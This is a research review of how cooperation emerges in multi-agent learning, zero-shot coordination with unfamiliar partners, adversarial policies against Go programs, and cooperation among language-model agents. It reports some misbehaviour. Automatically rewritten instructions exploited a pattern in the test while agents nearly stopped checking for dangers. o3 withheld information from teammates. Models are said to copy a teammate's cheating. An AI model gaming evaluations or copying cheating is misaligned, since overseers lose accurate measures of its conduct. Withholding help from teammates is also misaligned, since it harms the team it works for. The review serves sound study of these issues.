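In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) removed the need for an agent to see its partner's parameters. Their learning-aware agent plays a long series of games and remembers all of them, while an ordinary partner updates its policy after each batch of games. The agent can therefore learn by trial and error how its behaviour affects what the partner learns.

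The difficulty is giving it credit for this. If the partner learns from $B$ parallel games at once, an action in one game has only a small effect on the partner's update, but the updated policy then plays in all $B$ games. The method scores an action in game $b$ as

$$\frac{1}{B}\left(\text{reward left in this episode of game } b + \sum_{b'=1}^{B}\text{reward in later episodes of game } b'\right)$$

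With 100 parallel games, earning 1 point now counts the same as changing the partner enough to earn 0.01 extra points later in each game. Two earlier approaches gave too much weight to the current episode, and agents trained with them defected.

Learning-aware agents first learned to extort ordinary learners. For example, consider a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 1, mutual defection gives each 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while the cooperator gets −1. If the extorter cooperates with a cooperator 70% of the time and always defects against a defector, a partner that always cooperates averages $0.7 \times 2 - 1 = 0.4$ a round, while one that always defects gets 0. The partner therefore learns to cooperate, and the extorter averages $2 - 0.7 = 1.3$, more than it would get from mutual cooperation.

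If two such extorters meet, each faces the same incentives as the other's victims. An agent that cooperates loses 1 point but gains 1.4 on average in the next round, so both learn to cooperate more. In the experiments, agents that had learned to extort by training against ordinary learners became cooperative when they then trained with each other.

A group of only learning-aware agents couldn't escape mutual defection, because none of them had a partner that learned quickly enough for them to discover that they could influence it. They learned to cooperate only when the group also included ordinary, short-sighted learners.

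Meulemans and colleagues use the same idea to explain LOLA, in which each agent simulates its partner taking ordinary learning steps. If the agent simulates only a few steps, the simulated partner still resembles the real one, which is also trying to extort, and the two end up cooperating. Over many steps, the simulated partner becomes an ordinary learner that is easy to exploit, so both agents learn extortion and do badly against each other. When the researchers trained a new ordinary learner against one of these extortion policies, the policy did extort it.

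They also tested their method in a two-player version of Cleanup. Learning-aware agents that trained with a mixture of partners shared the cleaning more evenly and attacked each other less than agents trained with earlier methods. When paired with ordinary learners, the learning-aware agents left most of the cleaning to their partners. These exploited partners still earned more than they did when paired with agents trained with the earlier methods.

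### Cooperation from varied partners

The method still needed two kinds of agent that learned at different speeds. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, asked whether a single kind could learn at both speeds. Each of their agents has a recurrent network whose memory covers the whole match, so it can adapt to its partner during a match without changing its parameters. This ability is called in-context learning. Ordinary training changes the parameters more slowly, between matches.

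Each match was 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs used in the extortion example. An agent played half of its matches against another learning agent and half against a random fixed strategy, without being told which kind it faced. Each fixed strategy had five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The program drew each probability uniformly between 0 and 1.

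These random players give the agent a reason to test its partner. Suppose they reacted only to the agent's last move. Cooperating would then raise the agent's long-run score only if it made the partner more likely to cooperate by more than one half, because the agent gives up 1 point by cooperating and gains 2 when its partner cooperates. One random player in eight would respond that strongly. An agent that always defects would miss the gains from cooperating with those players, and one that always cooperates would score less than it could by defecting against most of the others, so the agent needs to find out which kind of partner it has.

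The researchers used two learning methods. One was a standard algorithm called advantage actor-critic (A2C), in which each agent treats the others as part of the environment. The other, predictive policy improvement (PPI), trains the network to predict observations, actions and rewards. Before each move, the agent uses those predictions to simulate the next 15 rounds and estimate the value $\hat{Q}$ of each action. It then chooses action $a$ after history $x$ with probability

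$$\pi(a \mid x) \propto p(a \mid x)\,\exp\left(\beta\hat{Q}(x,a)\right)$$

Here $p$ is the network's prediction of its own next action, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the estimates change $p$. After initial training on 200,000 matches between random players, the network trains on matches played with these adjusted predictions, which makes it more likely to choose the better actions.

With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues then removed parts of the design:

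| Training | Outcome between learning agents |
|---|---|
| Mixed partners, identity hidden | Cooperation |
| Mixed partners, identity revealed at the start | Defection |
| Other learning agents only | Defection |

The second row is the most informative because these agents met the same range of partners. When an agent knows at once that its partner is another learner, it can use a fixed policy for learners and doesn't need to adapt during the match. Its partner then has no adaptation to influence, so both are back to independent learning. The third row is harder to interpret for PPI because the researchers also replaced the initial training matches with random sequences of actions.

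They also tested the proposed explanation in stages, mainly with PPI:

1. They trained an agent only against random players. It learned to work out its partner's strategy and switch to the best reply within a match.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, taking advantage of the frozen agent's habit of adapting.
3. They took two agents that had learned extortion and trained them together. Each pushed the other towards cooperation within a match, and training then reinforced that cooperation over many matches.

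This is good evidence that the mechanism works in this game. In the full experiment, agents partway through training also tried to extort each other early in a match and cooperated more later. They mostly defected against partners that didn't reciprocate. Their cooperation was therefore selective, and they would probably exploit an agent that always cooperated.

The A2C results were less stable. In the third stage, the agents moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later returned to mutual defection, depending on the random starting point. The researchers also tuned the settings separately for each A2C experiment, so these results show what A2C can achieve with careful tuning.

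A more general concern is that every match ended after 100 rounds. An agent that knows which round is last gains by defecting in it. Its partner can anticipate this and defect one round earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Weis and colleagues say that, for networks as small as theirs, the fixed length approximates an endless game well enough. More capable agents might learn to exploit the ending.

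It is also unclear how to get the same variety of opponents in a richer game. Five random numbers produce a reasonable range of them in the prisoner's dilemma, but random movements in Cleanup would rarely amount to a strategy. Weis and colleagues suggest that large pretrained models may already have been trained on varied enough data, but they tested only small networks in the two-player prisoner's dilemma.

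### Learned reputations

In a large group, an agent may meet the same partner too rarely to learn much about it. *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces COOPER, a method that lets agents share their opinions of one another. Each agent scores every other agent between −1 and 1. One part of the agent's neural network combines its scores with those of its neighbours in a social network, and another revises a partner's score after the two play. Both parts learn only from rewards in the game, so nobody tells the agents that a high score is good or that cooperation should earn one.

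In the main experiment, the program paired ten agents at random in a game where an agent that helps loses 0.3 and its partner gains 0.5. On a network with a few highly connected agents, the agents cooperated 72.6% of the time. Cooperation dropped noticeably without gossip, and it never developed without scores based on the agents' own experience.

Song and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger groups:

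| Agents | Steps per episode | Cooperation after 30,000 steps | Average links between two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 72.6% | 1.5–1.7 |
| 30 | 150 | 39.8% | 2.4–2.6 |
| 60 | 300 | 33.6% | 2.9–3.1 |

Each pair still met about five times because the episodes were longer, so a lack of repeated contact doesn't explain the fall. Song and colleagues suspect that gossip spreads too slowly in larger groups. The larger groups may also have needed more training. If the 30,000 steps are steps of play, ten agents completed 600 episodes and 60 agents only 100.

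The learned reputations were also unlike human ones. When all agents were connected to each other, they lowered a partner's score after it cooperated and raised it after it defected. Two agents who both helped in one meeting both refused in the next, then helped again. Song and colleagues describe this pattern as stable because an agent that refuses out of turn gains 0.5 and then loses 0.3, for a net 0.2, the same as it would have earned by following the pattern. But with their discount factor of 0.99, refusing out of turn earns slightly more (0.203 against 0.200), so agents have little incentive to keep to the pattern.

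Cooperation also depended on honest gossip, falling from 72.6% to 47% when agents could misreport their opinions. It was only 38% when everyone began with a perfect reputation instead of a neutral one.

### Exploring enough to leave defection

Even when cooperation would last once established, agents that start out defecting may never find it. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, studied what happens if agents get a bonus for keeping their choices varied. Let $z$ be the logarithm of the odds that an agent cooperates, and $D$ the advantage it currently expects from cooperating over defecting. With an exploration bonus of strength $\eta$ (a different quantity from LOLA's $\eta$), learning follows

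$$\frac{dz}{dt} = D - \eta z$$

The last term gradually weakens any preference that current rewards don't support. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, $D = -c$, so $z$ settles at $-c/\eta$. This is always negative, so the agent cooperates less than half the time no matter how much it explores.

Geng and colleagues used a game in which defection damages the environment. Each player earns 4 points per step when both cooperate. If either defects, both then earn nothing until the environment recovers, which has a 5% chance of happening at each step. With a discount factor of 0.9, steady cooperation is worth 40 points to each player. Defecting once against a steady cooperator earns 5 points immediately but lowers the defector's total to about 16. But if the partner is going to defect anyway, cooperating only reduces a player's own reward. The game therefore resembles a stag hunt.

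With little exploration, about half of all starting policies led to cooperation and the rest to defection. With moderate exploration, all of them led to cooperation, because agents that had settled on defection kept trying the alternative. Too much exploration undermined cooperation because it also weakened agents' preference for cooperating. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that random moves may not help an agent try cooperation in games where it takes a long sequence of actions.

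### What the successful cases share

Methods that leave the agents' own rewards unchanged rely on actions having later consequences. In LOLA and the experiments with mixed partners, these consequences come from a partner's response. With reputation, they can come from a partner the agent has never met, and in the exploration study they come partly from the environment. The kinship experiment worked without such consequences only because its designers had made a relative's gain part of the agent's own reward.

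Agents also need information about one another, and how they get it matters. A record of past moves or a shared reputation lets an agent reward cooperators and refuse to cooperate with defectors. But when Weis and colleagues told their agents what kind of partner they had, the agents had no reason to adapt and did not cooperate.

Varied partners gave agents a reason to cooperate. In both studies of mixed partners, learners trained only with one another defected, so capable agents may be less likely to learn to cooperate if they are all similar. However, both studies used two-player games, while the agents in Song and colleagues' larger groups learned from scratch with others of the same kind. Training larger groups with varied partners would show whether variety can offset the fall in cooperation as groups grow.

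## Does the cooperation hold up with unfamiliar partners and opponents?

Agents that train only with copies of themselves often play badly with anyone else, because they develop conventions that a new partner doesn't know. Training with varied partners has helped agents work with people in a simple cooking game. In 2026, language models wrote programs that cooperated with unfamiliar partners on tests that earlier methods had failed. Opponents are a harder test because they can look for an agent's weaknesses, and even a superhuman Go program lost almost every game to opponents trained to beat it.

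### Ten levers

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, used a lever game to explain why self-play produces poor partners. Two players who cannot talk each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, the pair receives that lever's reward, and otherwise it receives nothing. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

If an agent pulls lever $i$, which pays $r_i$, with probability $p_i$, it earns on average with a copy of itself

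$$J = \sum_{i=1}^{10} r_i\,p_i^2$$

The agent reaches the maximum score of 1 by always pulling the same lever, which can be any of the nine worth 1 point. Early in training, chance makes one of them slightly more likely than the others. That lever then produces more matches and more reward, so learning pushes both copies further towards it. If one training run settles on lever 3 and another on lever 7, each agent scores 1 with its own copy, but the two score 0 when paired with each other. Over many runs, separately trained agents match one time in nine and average 0.11.

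The 0.9 lever is the safe choice because it is the only one that an unfamiliar partner can also single out. Two players who reason this way get a reward of 0.9. Within a single self-play run, though, that is 0.1 less than the maximum, so an agent that finds the maximum never chooses the 0.9 lever.

Zero-shot coordination means cooperating well with a partner not met in training, without time to practise together. Researchers usually measure it with cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs.

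### Other-play

The nine 1-point levers are interchangeable, since swapping their labels leaves the game unchanged. Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, uses such symmetries. The agent still trains with a copy of itself, but in each episode a random symmetry $\phi$ relabels what the copy sees and does:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J\left(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\right)\right]$$

Suppose the agent pulls the 0.9 lever with probability $q$. However it divides the rest among the other nine, the shuffled copy matches it there only one time in nine, so its average reward is

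$$0.9q^2 + \frac{(1-q)^2}{9}$$

This is 0.11 at $q = 0$ and reaches its maximum of 0.9 at $q = 1$, so the agent does best by learning the safe choice.

Hu and colleagues then tried other-play on Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Players give a limited number of hints about colour or number, and earn up to 25 points by playing cards in the right order. Agents can develop private meanings for these hints. One self-play agent used a colour hint to tell its partner to discard its first card, while an agent from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card. Other-play shuffled the five colours, so a convention tied to one colour no longer worked.

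| Training method | Score with training partner | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with a side task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The side task was to predict whether a card was playable, which encouraged agents to rely on the literal content of hints. It helped slightly more than other-play, and combining the two worked best.

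Twenty members of a board-game club each played one game with the best agent trained with both methods and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The other-play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 shuffled decks, lower on 3 and the same on 2. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in their random starting point, so a good cross-play score did not guarantee good play with people.

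Other-play also requires the designer to know the game's symmetries, and it can leave ties. Suppose there were two safe levers, A and B. Each gives a reward of 0.9 if both players choose it, and B also gives 0.1 if the partner chooses one of the nine ordinary levers. A and B are not interchangeable, so the shuffling never swaps them. Always choosing A and always choosing B both get the maximum score under other-play, but an A player and a B player get nothing together. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proved that other-play fails to break such ties consistently. They added a tie-breaking rule that solves the formal problem, but concluded that the formal problem therefore doesn't capture zero-shot coordination, which was supposed to do without such arbitrary rules.

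### Cooking with people

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested agents with people in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it for a shared reward of 20. The five kitchen layouts include a narrow ring, where the cooks collide unless both walk in the same direction, and a pair of separate rooms, where neither cook can finish a soup alone.

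The researchers expected self-play to work less well in this cooperative setting than in competitive games. In a competitive game, an agent that prepares for the best possible opponent can only benefit from its opponent's mistakes. In their example, the agent expects 3 points but gets 7 because its opponent errs. In a cooperative game, an agent may choose a plan worth 8 points that depends on a skilled partner, then get 1 when the partner errs.

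"On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination" used a cooking game based on Overcooked to compare agents trained by self-play or population-based training with agents trained alongside a model of a human player. The model learned to imitate people from recordings of about 16 two-player games per kitchen. Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agents trained with the human model scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. Their overall advantage was statistically significant over both self-play (p = 0.01) and population-based training (p < 0.01).

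That analysis left out 41 games, many of them because the person seemed to be testing the agent instead of cooking. With those games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The advantage was also smaller than in simulation, probably because real people worked out the agents' habits and adjusted to them.

Some of these habits were easy to see. In one kitchen, self-play agents used only the top pot, so they waited for its soup while the person filled the bottom one. In the ring-shaped kitchen, they would walk in only one direction and kept bumping into people until the person gave way.

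### Fictitious co-play

Training a whole population together doesn't necessarily prevent such habits. When all players share a reward, the population has an incentive to agree on one way of playing. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, therefore kept the partners apart. Their method, fictitious co-play, has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play. Save a copy of each at the start of training, when it has reached half its final score, and at the end.
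2. Freeze all 96 copies and train a new agent with partners drawn from them at random.

Partners from separate runs follow different conventions, and the earlier copies vary in skill. Because the partners are frozen, the new agent has to adapt to them.

The early copies turned out to matter most. The table shows average deliveries per game with three kinds of unfamiliar partner.

| Partner | Trained with all copies | Trained with finished copies only |
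|---|---|---|
| Model of a human player | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Reducing the number of original agents from 32 to four, while keeping their early copies, lowered the score with the human model to 8.4. These twelve partners of mixed skill were still better preparation than 32 skilled ones. Increasing the number of original agents from 32 to 128 raised the score only from 10.6 to 10.8.

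Strouse and colleagues also recruited 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games with a mix of agents. People delivered more soup with the fictitious co-play agent than with agents trained by self-play, in a population, or with a human model (p < 0.001 in each case). They also preferred it to all three, though the preference over the agent trained with a human model was only narrowly significant (p = 0.047). In most kitchens it moved around more than the other agents, which suggests that it got stuck less often. It also used both pots about as evenly as people did.

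This success depends on people wanting what the game rewards. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with onions and tomatoes, where a person might prefer to cook tomato soup. A fictitious co-play agent added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless. Its training partners had all pursued high scores, so it had never encountered such preferences.

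Designers can also choose training partners that follow different conventions, instead of relying on separate training runs to produce that variety. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only the agent trained with such partners beat the average that people achieved with an expert human partner (p = 0.045).

### Unfamiliar partners or unfamiliar situations?

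Carroll and colleagues had considered another explanation for their results but thought it unlikely. Partners who act a little randomly take an agent into situations it would never reach with its own copy, and practice in those situations might explain the benefit. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *OvercookedV2*. They trained ten agents separately by self-play, but started each episode from a situation recorded when two of the agents had played together. The agents never trained with each other, so they couldn't develop a shared convention. The table shows average scores in the three kitchens where ordinary self-play agents had trouble with strangers.

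| Kitchen | Self-play: own copy | Self-play: stranger | Varied starts: own copy | Varied starts: stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Separate rooms | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Long counter | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Much of the apparent failure to cooperate therefore came from difficulty with unfamiliar situations. This may also explain why early copies were so useful in fictitious co-play, since a clumsy partner leaves dishes and onions in odd places. However, the varied starting points came from games between the same ten agents that the researchers later tested, so the method would probably help less with a partner from outside that group. A gap of 71 points also remained in the ring, where walking direction is a real convention.

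To test conventions more directly, Gessler and colleagues designed new kitchens in which only one cook can see which recipe to make. There are three types:

- In "demo cook" kitchens, the other cook has to infer the recipe from the ingredients its partner uses.
- In "grounded coordination" kitchens, the informed cook can pay to press a button that reveals the recipe.
- In "test-time protocol" kitchens, there is no button, but both cooks learn whether a delivery was correct, so they can work out a set of signals as they play.

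Self-play agents typically avoided the penalty for using the button by inventing a signal, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter. Unfamiliar partners misread the signal and sometimes lost points by repeatedly delivering the wrong dish. Varied starting points were not enough to solve this problem, and neither other-play nor fictitious co-play came close to the scores that self-play agents got with their own copies.

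### Following a partner's attention

Sometimes removing private conventions leaves two players with nothing to coordinate on. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* with a game in which two agents must pick the same one of five interchangeable cards, so there is no safe choice like the 0.9 lever. Self-play agents always matched their own partner but matched strangers only at chance level, and other-play agents matched every partner only at chance level.

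People could solve this by watching where the other person looks. The new method, MATE, gives agents something similar. Each agent's network computes an attention map, which shows how much weight it gives each part of the image, and its partner receives the map one step later. Training combines other-play with a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2T}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\sum_{e} q^j_t(e)\,\log p^i_t(e)$$

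Here $T$ is the length of the episode, $p^i_t(e)$ is the share of agent $i$'s attention on object $e$ at step $t$, and $q^j_t(e)$ is larger the sooner $i$'s partner $j$ will attend to $e$. The penalty is low when each agent attends to what its partner is about to attend to.

MATE agents picked the same card 87% of the time with their training partner and 82% with strangers, compared with 20% by chance. Ordinary other-play agents could not exchange information during the game, so part of MATE's advantage came from adding a channel. But agents that had the channel without other-play, or without the penalty, still matched strangers only at the chance rate, because they did not use the channel in a way that strangers could understand.

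The improvement was smaller in a demo cook kitchen, where MATE scored 132 in cross-play and other-play scored 117. The two cooks' views overlapped only about two-thirds of the time. Benintendi and colleagues also found that centring the image on the agent made a much bigger difference, raising other-play's score from 47 in Gessler and colleagues' version to 117. MATE needs a program that identifies the important objects during training, and nobody has tested it with people, who have no attention map to send.

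### Programs written by language models

In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had language models write the agents, whereas Gessler and colleagues had expected further progress to require new learning algorithms. Each model had up to two hours to write, test and revise a program. It could test the program only with copies of that program or with partners it wrote itself, but it was told that the eventual partner would come from a separate session. The language models took no part in the final games.

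The table shows cross-play scores in the simple version of each new kitchen, with scores from games with an agent's own copy in brackets.

| Method | Demo cook | Grounded coordination | Test-time protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 36 (172) | −55 (154) | −81 (145) |
| Self-play with varied starts | 112 (170) | −17 (156) | −55 (161) |
| Other-play | 47 (149) | 4 (122) | −3 (121) |
| Fictitious co-play | 1 (22) | 46 (64) | 6 (35) |
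| Program by GPT-6 Astra | 191 (198) | 137 (138) | 155 (161) |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 196 (200) | 134 (134) | 172 (174) |

The programs signalled which convention they would use, detected when a partner departed from it, and tried another. Programs written by models from different companies also worked together, and the best pairing was GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1.

Separate sessions of one model share everything the model learned beforehand, so they are less independent than separate training runs. The programs' success probably doesn't come mainly from memory of these particular kitchens, since GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six and the programs also did well in two new ones. A shared sense of what a reasonable cook would do is harder to rule out as an explanation, but people rely on something similar when they work with strangers.

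In Hanabi, the result depends a lot on the choice of partner. Chirra and colleagues tested players with partners made by the same method, with bots trained on human games, and with a bot that follows written conventions used by human players.

| Player | Same method, separate run | Bots trained on human games | Bot using human conventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Self-play with a large bonus for varied choices | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
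| Claude Fable 5.1's program | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| The same, given the written conventions | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Neural network guided by such a program | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

Self-play with a large bonus for varied choices almost eliminated private conventions between runs, but its agents did worse than ordinary self-play agents when playing with the bots trained on human games. Separate runs of a method can therefore agree with one another and still play unlike people. The guided network in the last row combined the strengths of both approaches by learning through self-play with a penalty for departing from the program's moves. Chirra and colleagues did not test any of these players with people.

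### Melting Pot

The tests so far involve players who share a reward. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) extends them to the full range of games, including social dilemmas. It separates the players in a game from the substrate, which is the map, objects and rules. Designers can train their agents on the substrate as much as they like. The test then fills some of the player slots with a background population of agents that the trained agents have never met. Each combination of a substrate and a background population is a test scenario.

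Cleanup, the river-cleaning game from earlier sections, is one of the substrates. One scenario might put a few of the tested agents, called the focal population, among strangers who clean the river, and another among strangers who never do. Agents that had learned only to rely on one another's cleaning might do well in the first and badly in the second. Most substrates have around eight players, so a scenario can test a group as well as a single newcomer. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) compares this mixing of populations to immigration, which is where the name comes from.

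Because the map and rules stay the same, a drop in score points to the new players. Strangers also create unfamiliar situations, though, so the drop could still have either of the causes that Gessler and colleagues separated. If the score counts only what the focal agents earn, it measures how well they cope with strangers, which is not always the same as cooperating with them. For example, agents that let helpful strangers do all the cleaning will look successful.

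### Opponents that look for weaknesses

An unfamiliar partner usually shares the agent's goal, but an opponent may train specifically to beat it. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained new opponents to compete against simulated humanoids that had learned by self-play. The new opponents won reliably with movements that looked random and uncoordinated. The agents' networks responded very differently to these movements than to a normal opponent's. Further training protected an agent against one such opponent, but the researchers could then train another that beat it.

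In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues found the same problem at a much higher level of skill. The opponents they trained won more than 97% of games against KataGo, a leading Go program, at superhuman settings. They won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, though they didn't play Go well in general. The strategy also worked against other superhuman programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help. DeepMind's games testers had likewise beaten capture-the-flag agents by studying their habits, but they needed a fixed map.

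A very strong player can have such a weakness because training mostly improves average results. If one kind of opponent appears in one of every 100,000 training games, losing to it every time lowers the agent's win rate by only 0.001 percentage points. Training therefore does little to fix the weakness, but an opponent that has found it can use it in every game.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences: training the program on hand-made examples of the dangerous positions, alternating repeatedly between training new attackers and training the defender, and changing the network's design. Some of the defences stopped already known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same general strategy.

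### Too little variety, or a flaw in learning from play?

The evidence mostly suggests that agents struggle with unfamiliar partners because their training partners were too similar. When Strouse and colleagues changed only the training partners, keeping the learning algorithm and network the same, the resulting agents worked better with people. More self-play, in which an agent plays only with copies of itself, wouldn't have had the same effect. In the lever game, an agent that has settled on lever 3 already gets a perfect score with its copy, so further training gives it no incentive to change.

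The agent's objective also matters. Chirra and colleagues gave the same language models the same time and tools, but asked some to maximise the score with their own copy and others to maximise the score with a stranger. When asked to do well with their own copy, more capable models wrote programs that scored higher with it, but their scores dropped more with strangers. Greater ability therefore didn't prevent private conventions when nothing in the goal discouraged them.

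Training against varied opponents should in principle be enough to prepare a program for unfamiliar ones. Hu and colleagues note that when self-play converges in a two-player game of pure competition, it reaches an equilibrium. In a balanced game with no draws, an equilibrium player wins at least half its games on average against anyone, so a program that loses 97% of its games must be far from equilibrium. But Go has far too many strategies for any program to practise against them all, so it has to generalise from the ones it meets.

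The failed defences suggest that generalising to new attacks is a separate problem. Even after repeated training against new attackers, which its earlier training had lacked, the program lost to variations on a strategy it had practised against. Tseng and colleagues therefore name two gaps, the diversity of training and the ability of a defence to generalise. More varied opponents may narrow the first gap, but a program that learns each attack separately will remain vulnerable to new attacks.

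## Does multi-agent training make language-model agents cooperate?

Training language models in groups can make them better at teamwork, but it doesn't reliably make them more willing to cooperate. In the most direct test so far, from November 2026, agents that shared one reward offered each other more help as training went on but relied on each other less in a stag hunt. Commercial models already differ widely in how often they cooperate, and many copy a teammate's cheating without further training. This makes it hard to tell whether group training caused an incident at OpenAI in July 2026.

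### When helping costs nothing

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested eight models from 2025 in a game with no social dilemma. Ten instances of the same model each had two tasks at a time, and each task required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. Agents could request any piece and send copies of their own. Their instructions told them to maximise the group's revenue, but sending a piece neither raised nor lowered the sender's own revenue.

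A simple program that always asked, sent and submitted completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Teams of OpenAI's o3 completed 34, or 17% of that, while teams of the weaker o3-mini completed 103, or 50%.

Agents could fail because they withheld information or because they didn't ask for what they needed. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, software sent every useful request, to test whether agents would reply. In the other, software answered every request truthfully, to test whether agents would ask for the right information and submit their work. The table shows results as a percentage of the best possible score.

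| Model | No automation | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |

When replies were automatic, o3 played almost perfectly, so it could clearly ask and submit. Yadav and colleagues concluded that it was unwilling to share. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but was bad at asking.

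The o3-mini result is a reason for caution. Automating its requests cut its score from 50% to 17%, though there is no obvious reason this would make an agent less willing to help. The flood of requests may have confused it. For o3, there is other evidence of unwillingness. About 39% of its private notes contained explicit talk of withholding or bargaining, and a small bonus for each piece shared, worth 10% of a task, nearly tripled its output.

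### When helping has a price

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, compared 25 models on 38 standard games in 51,906 trials. The models were about equally good at coordinating when their interests matched. But in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

The identity of a model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size or reasoning ability. Between generations, cooperation fell from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 6% in GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% in Gemini 3 Flash. Differences in training probably explain much of this variation, but the comparison can't show which part of training mattered.

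The models also differed in repeated games of ten rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, so its cooperation apparently depended on having another round to play. Weis and colleagues' agents might share this weakness, since they also trained on matches of fixed length.

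Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, measured how much an agent had to gain before it would help. The agent could either answer an easy question for 0.35 points or pay a fee $k$ to discover a hidden danger in its partner's task and warn the partner. If the agent received a share $\alpha$ of a team bonus worth 1 point, its gain from helping was

$$m = \alpha - 0.35 - k$$

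With a fee of 0.10, the helper gave up 0.45 points in total, so helping always benefited the team but benefited the helper only if its share was above 45%. GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when helping would lower its own score by 0.05, and always helped when it would raise its score by 0.05. Claude Fable 5 helped in 98% of the decisions where helping lowered its own score, although it calculated the payoffs correctly. In some of its explanations, it prioritized preventing the partner's unsafe choice over avoiding its own loss.

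Those tests used a scripted partner. In the full game, with a live partner, Fable 5 paid to find the danger 56% of the time when there was no fee, but only 6% when the fee was 0.15. Its willingness to help at a loss therefore depended heavily on the setting.

### Training models together

"Multi-agent training" covers several procedures. *Compositional RL* (2026) lists self-play, training every model on the team's result, and training only the model that assigns the work while the others stay fixed. These procedures reward different behaviour, so they may not all have the same effect on cooperation.

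*Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) trained pairs of models on problems without supplying the correct answers. Each model answered a problem several times and earned a reward whenever its answer matched the other model's most common answer. This improved average performance on seven benchmarks by 3.0–7.9%. Models from different families made less similar mistakes and usually learned more from each other than models from the same family. The result shows that joint training can improve reasoning, but it doesn't show that joint training produces cooperation, because the models didn't exchange messages or help each other during a task.

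Other methods reward communication directly. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) describes a method that scores agents' individual statements and requests for information, as well as their private choices and calculations. Three small models trained this way improved on all seven unseen collaboration tasks and beat the strongest alternative by an average of about three points per task. This information sharing isn't emergent under the code-and-reward test, because the designers rewarded it, but its transfer to new tasks is still useful.

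Agents rewarded only for the final result can find ways to succeed without helping. Malenfant used an automatic method to rewrite the instructions for the model Muse Spark 1.1, and team success rose from 22% to 100%, but the rate at which agents paid to look for dangers fell from 51% to 0.3%. The new instructions relied on a pattern in these games, where the option that looked best was always the dangerous one. Removing the pattern cut success to 12.5%, and reversing it cut success to zero.

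### Teams that learn how to organise

A team can also learn without any change to its members' networks. In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) built a team from o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. After the team discussed some practice problems, o3-mini read the transcripts and proposed changes to the members' roles, the order of discussion and who saw which messages. The team tried these changes on other problems and kept up to ten strategies, which it then used on new benchmarks.

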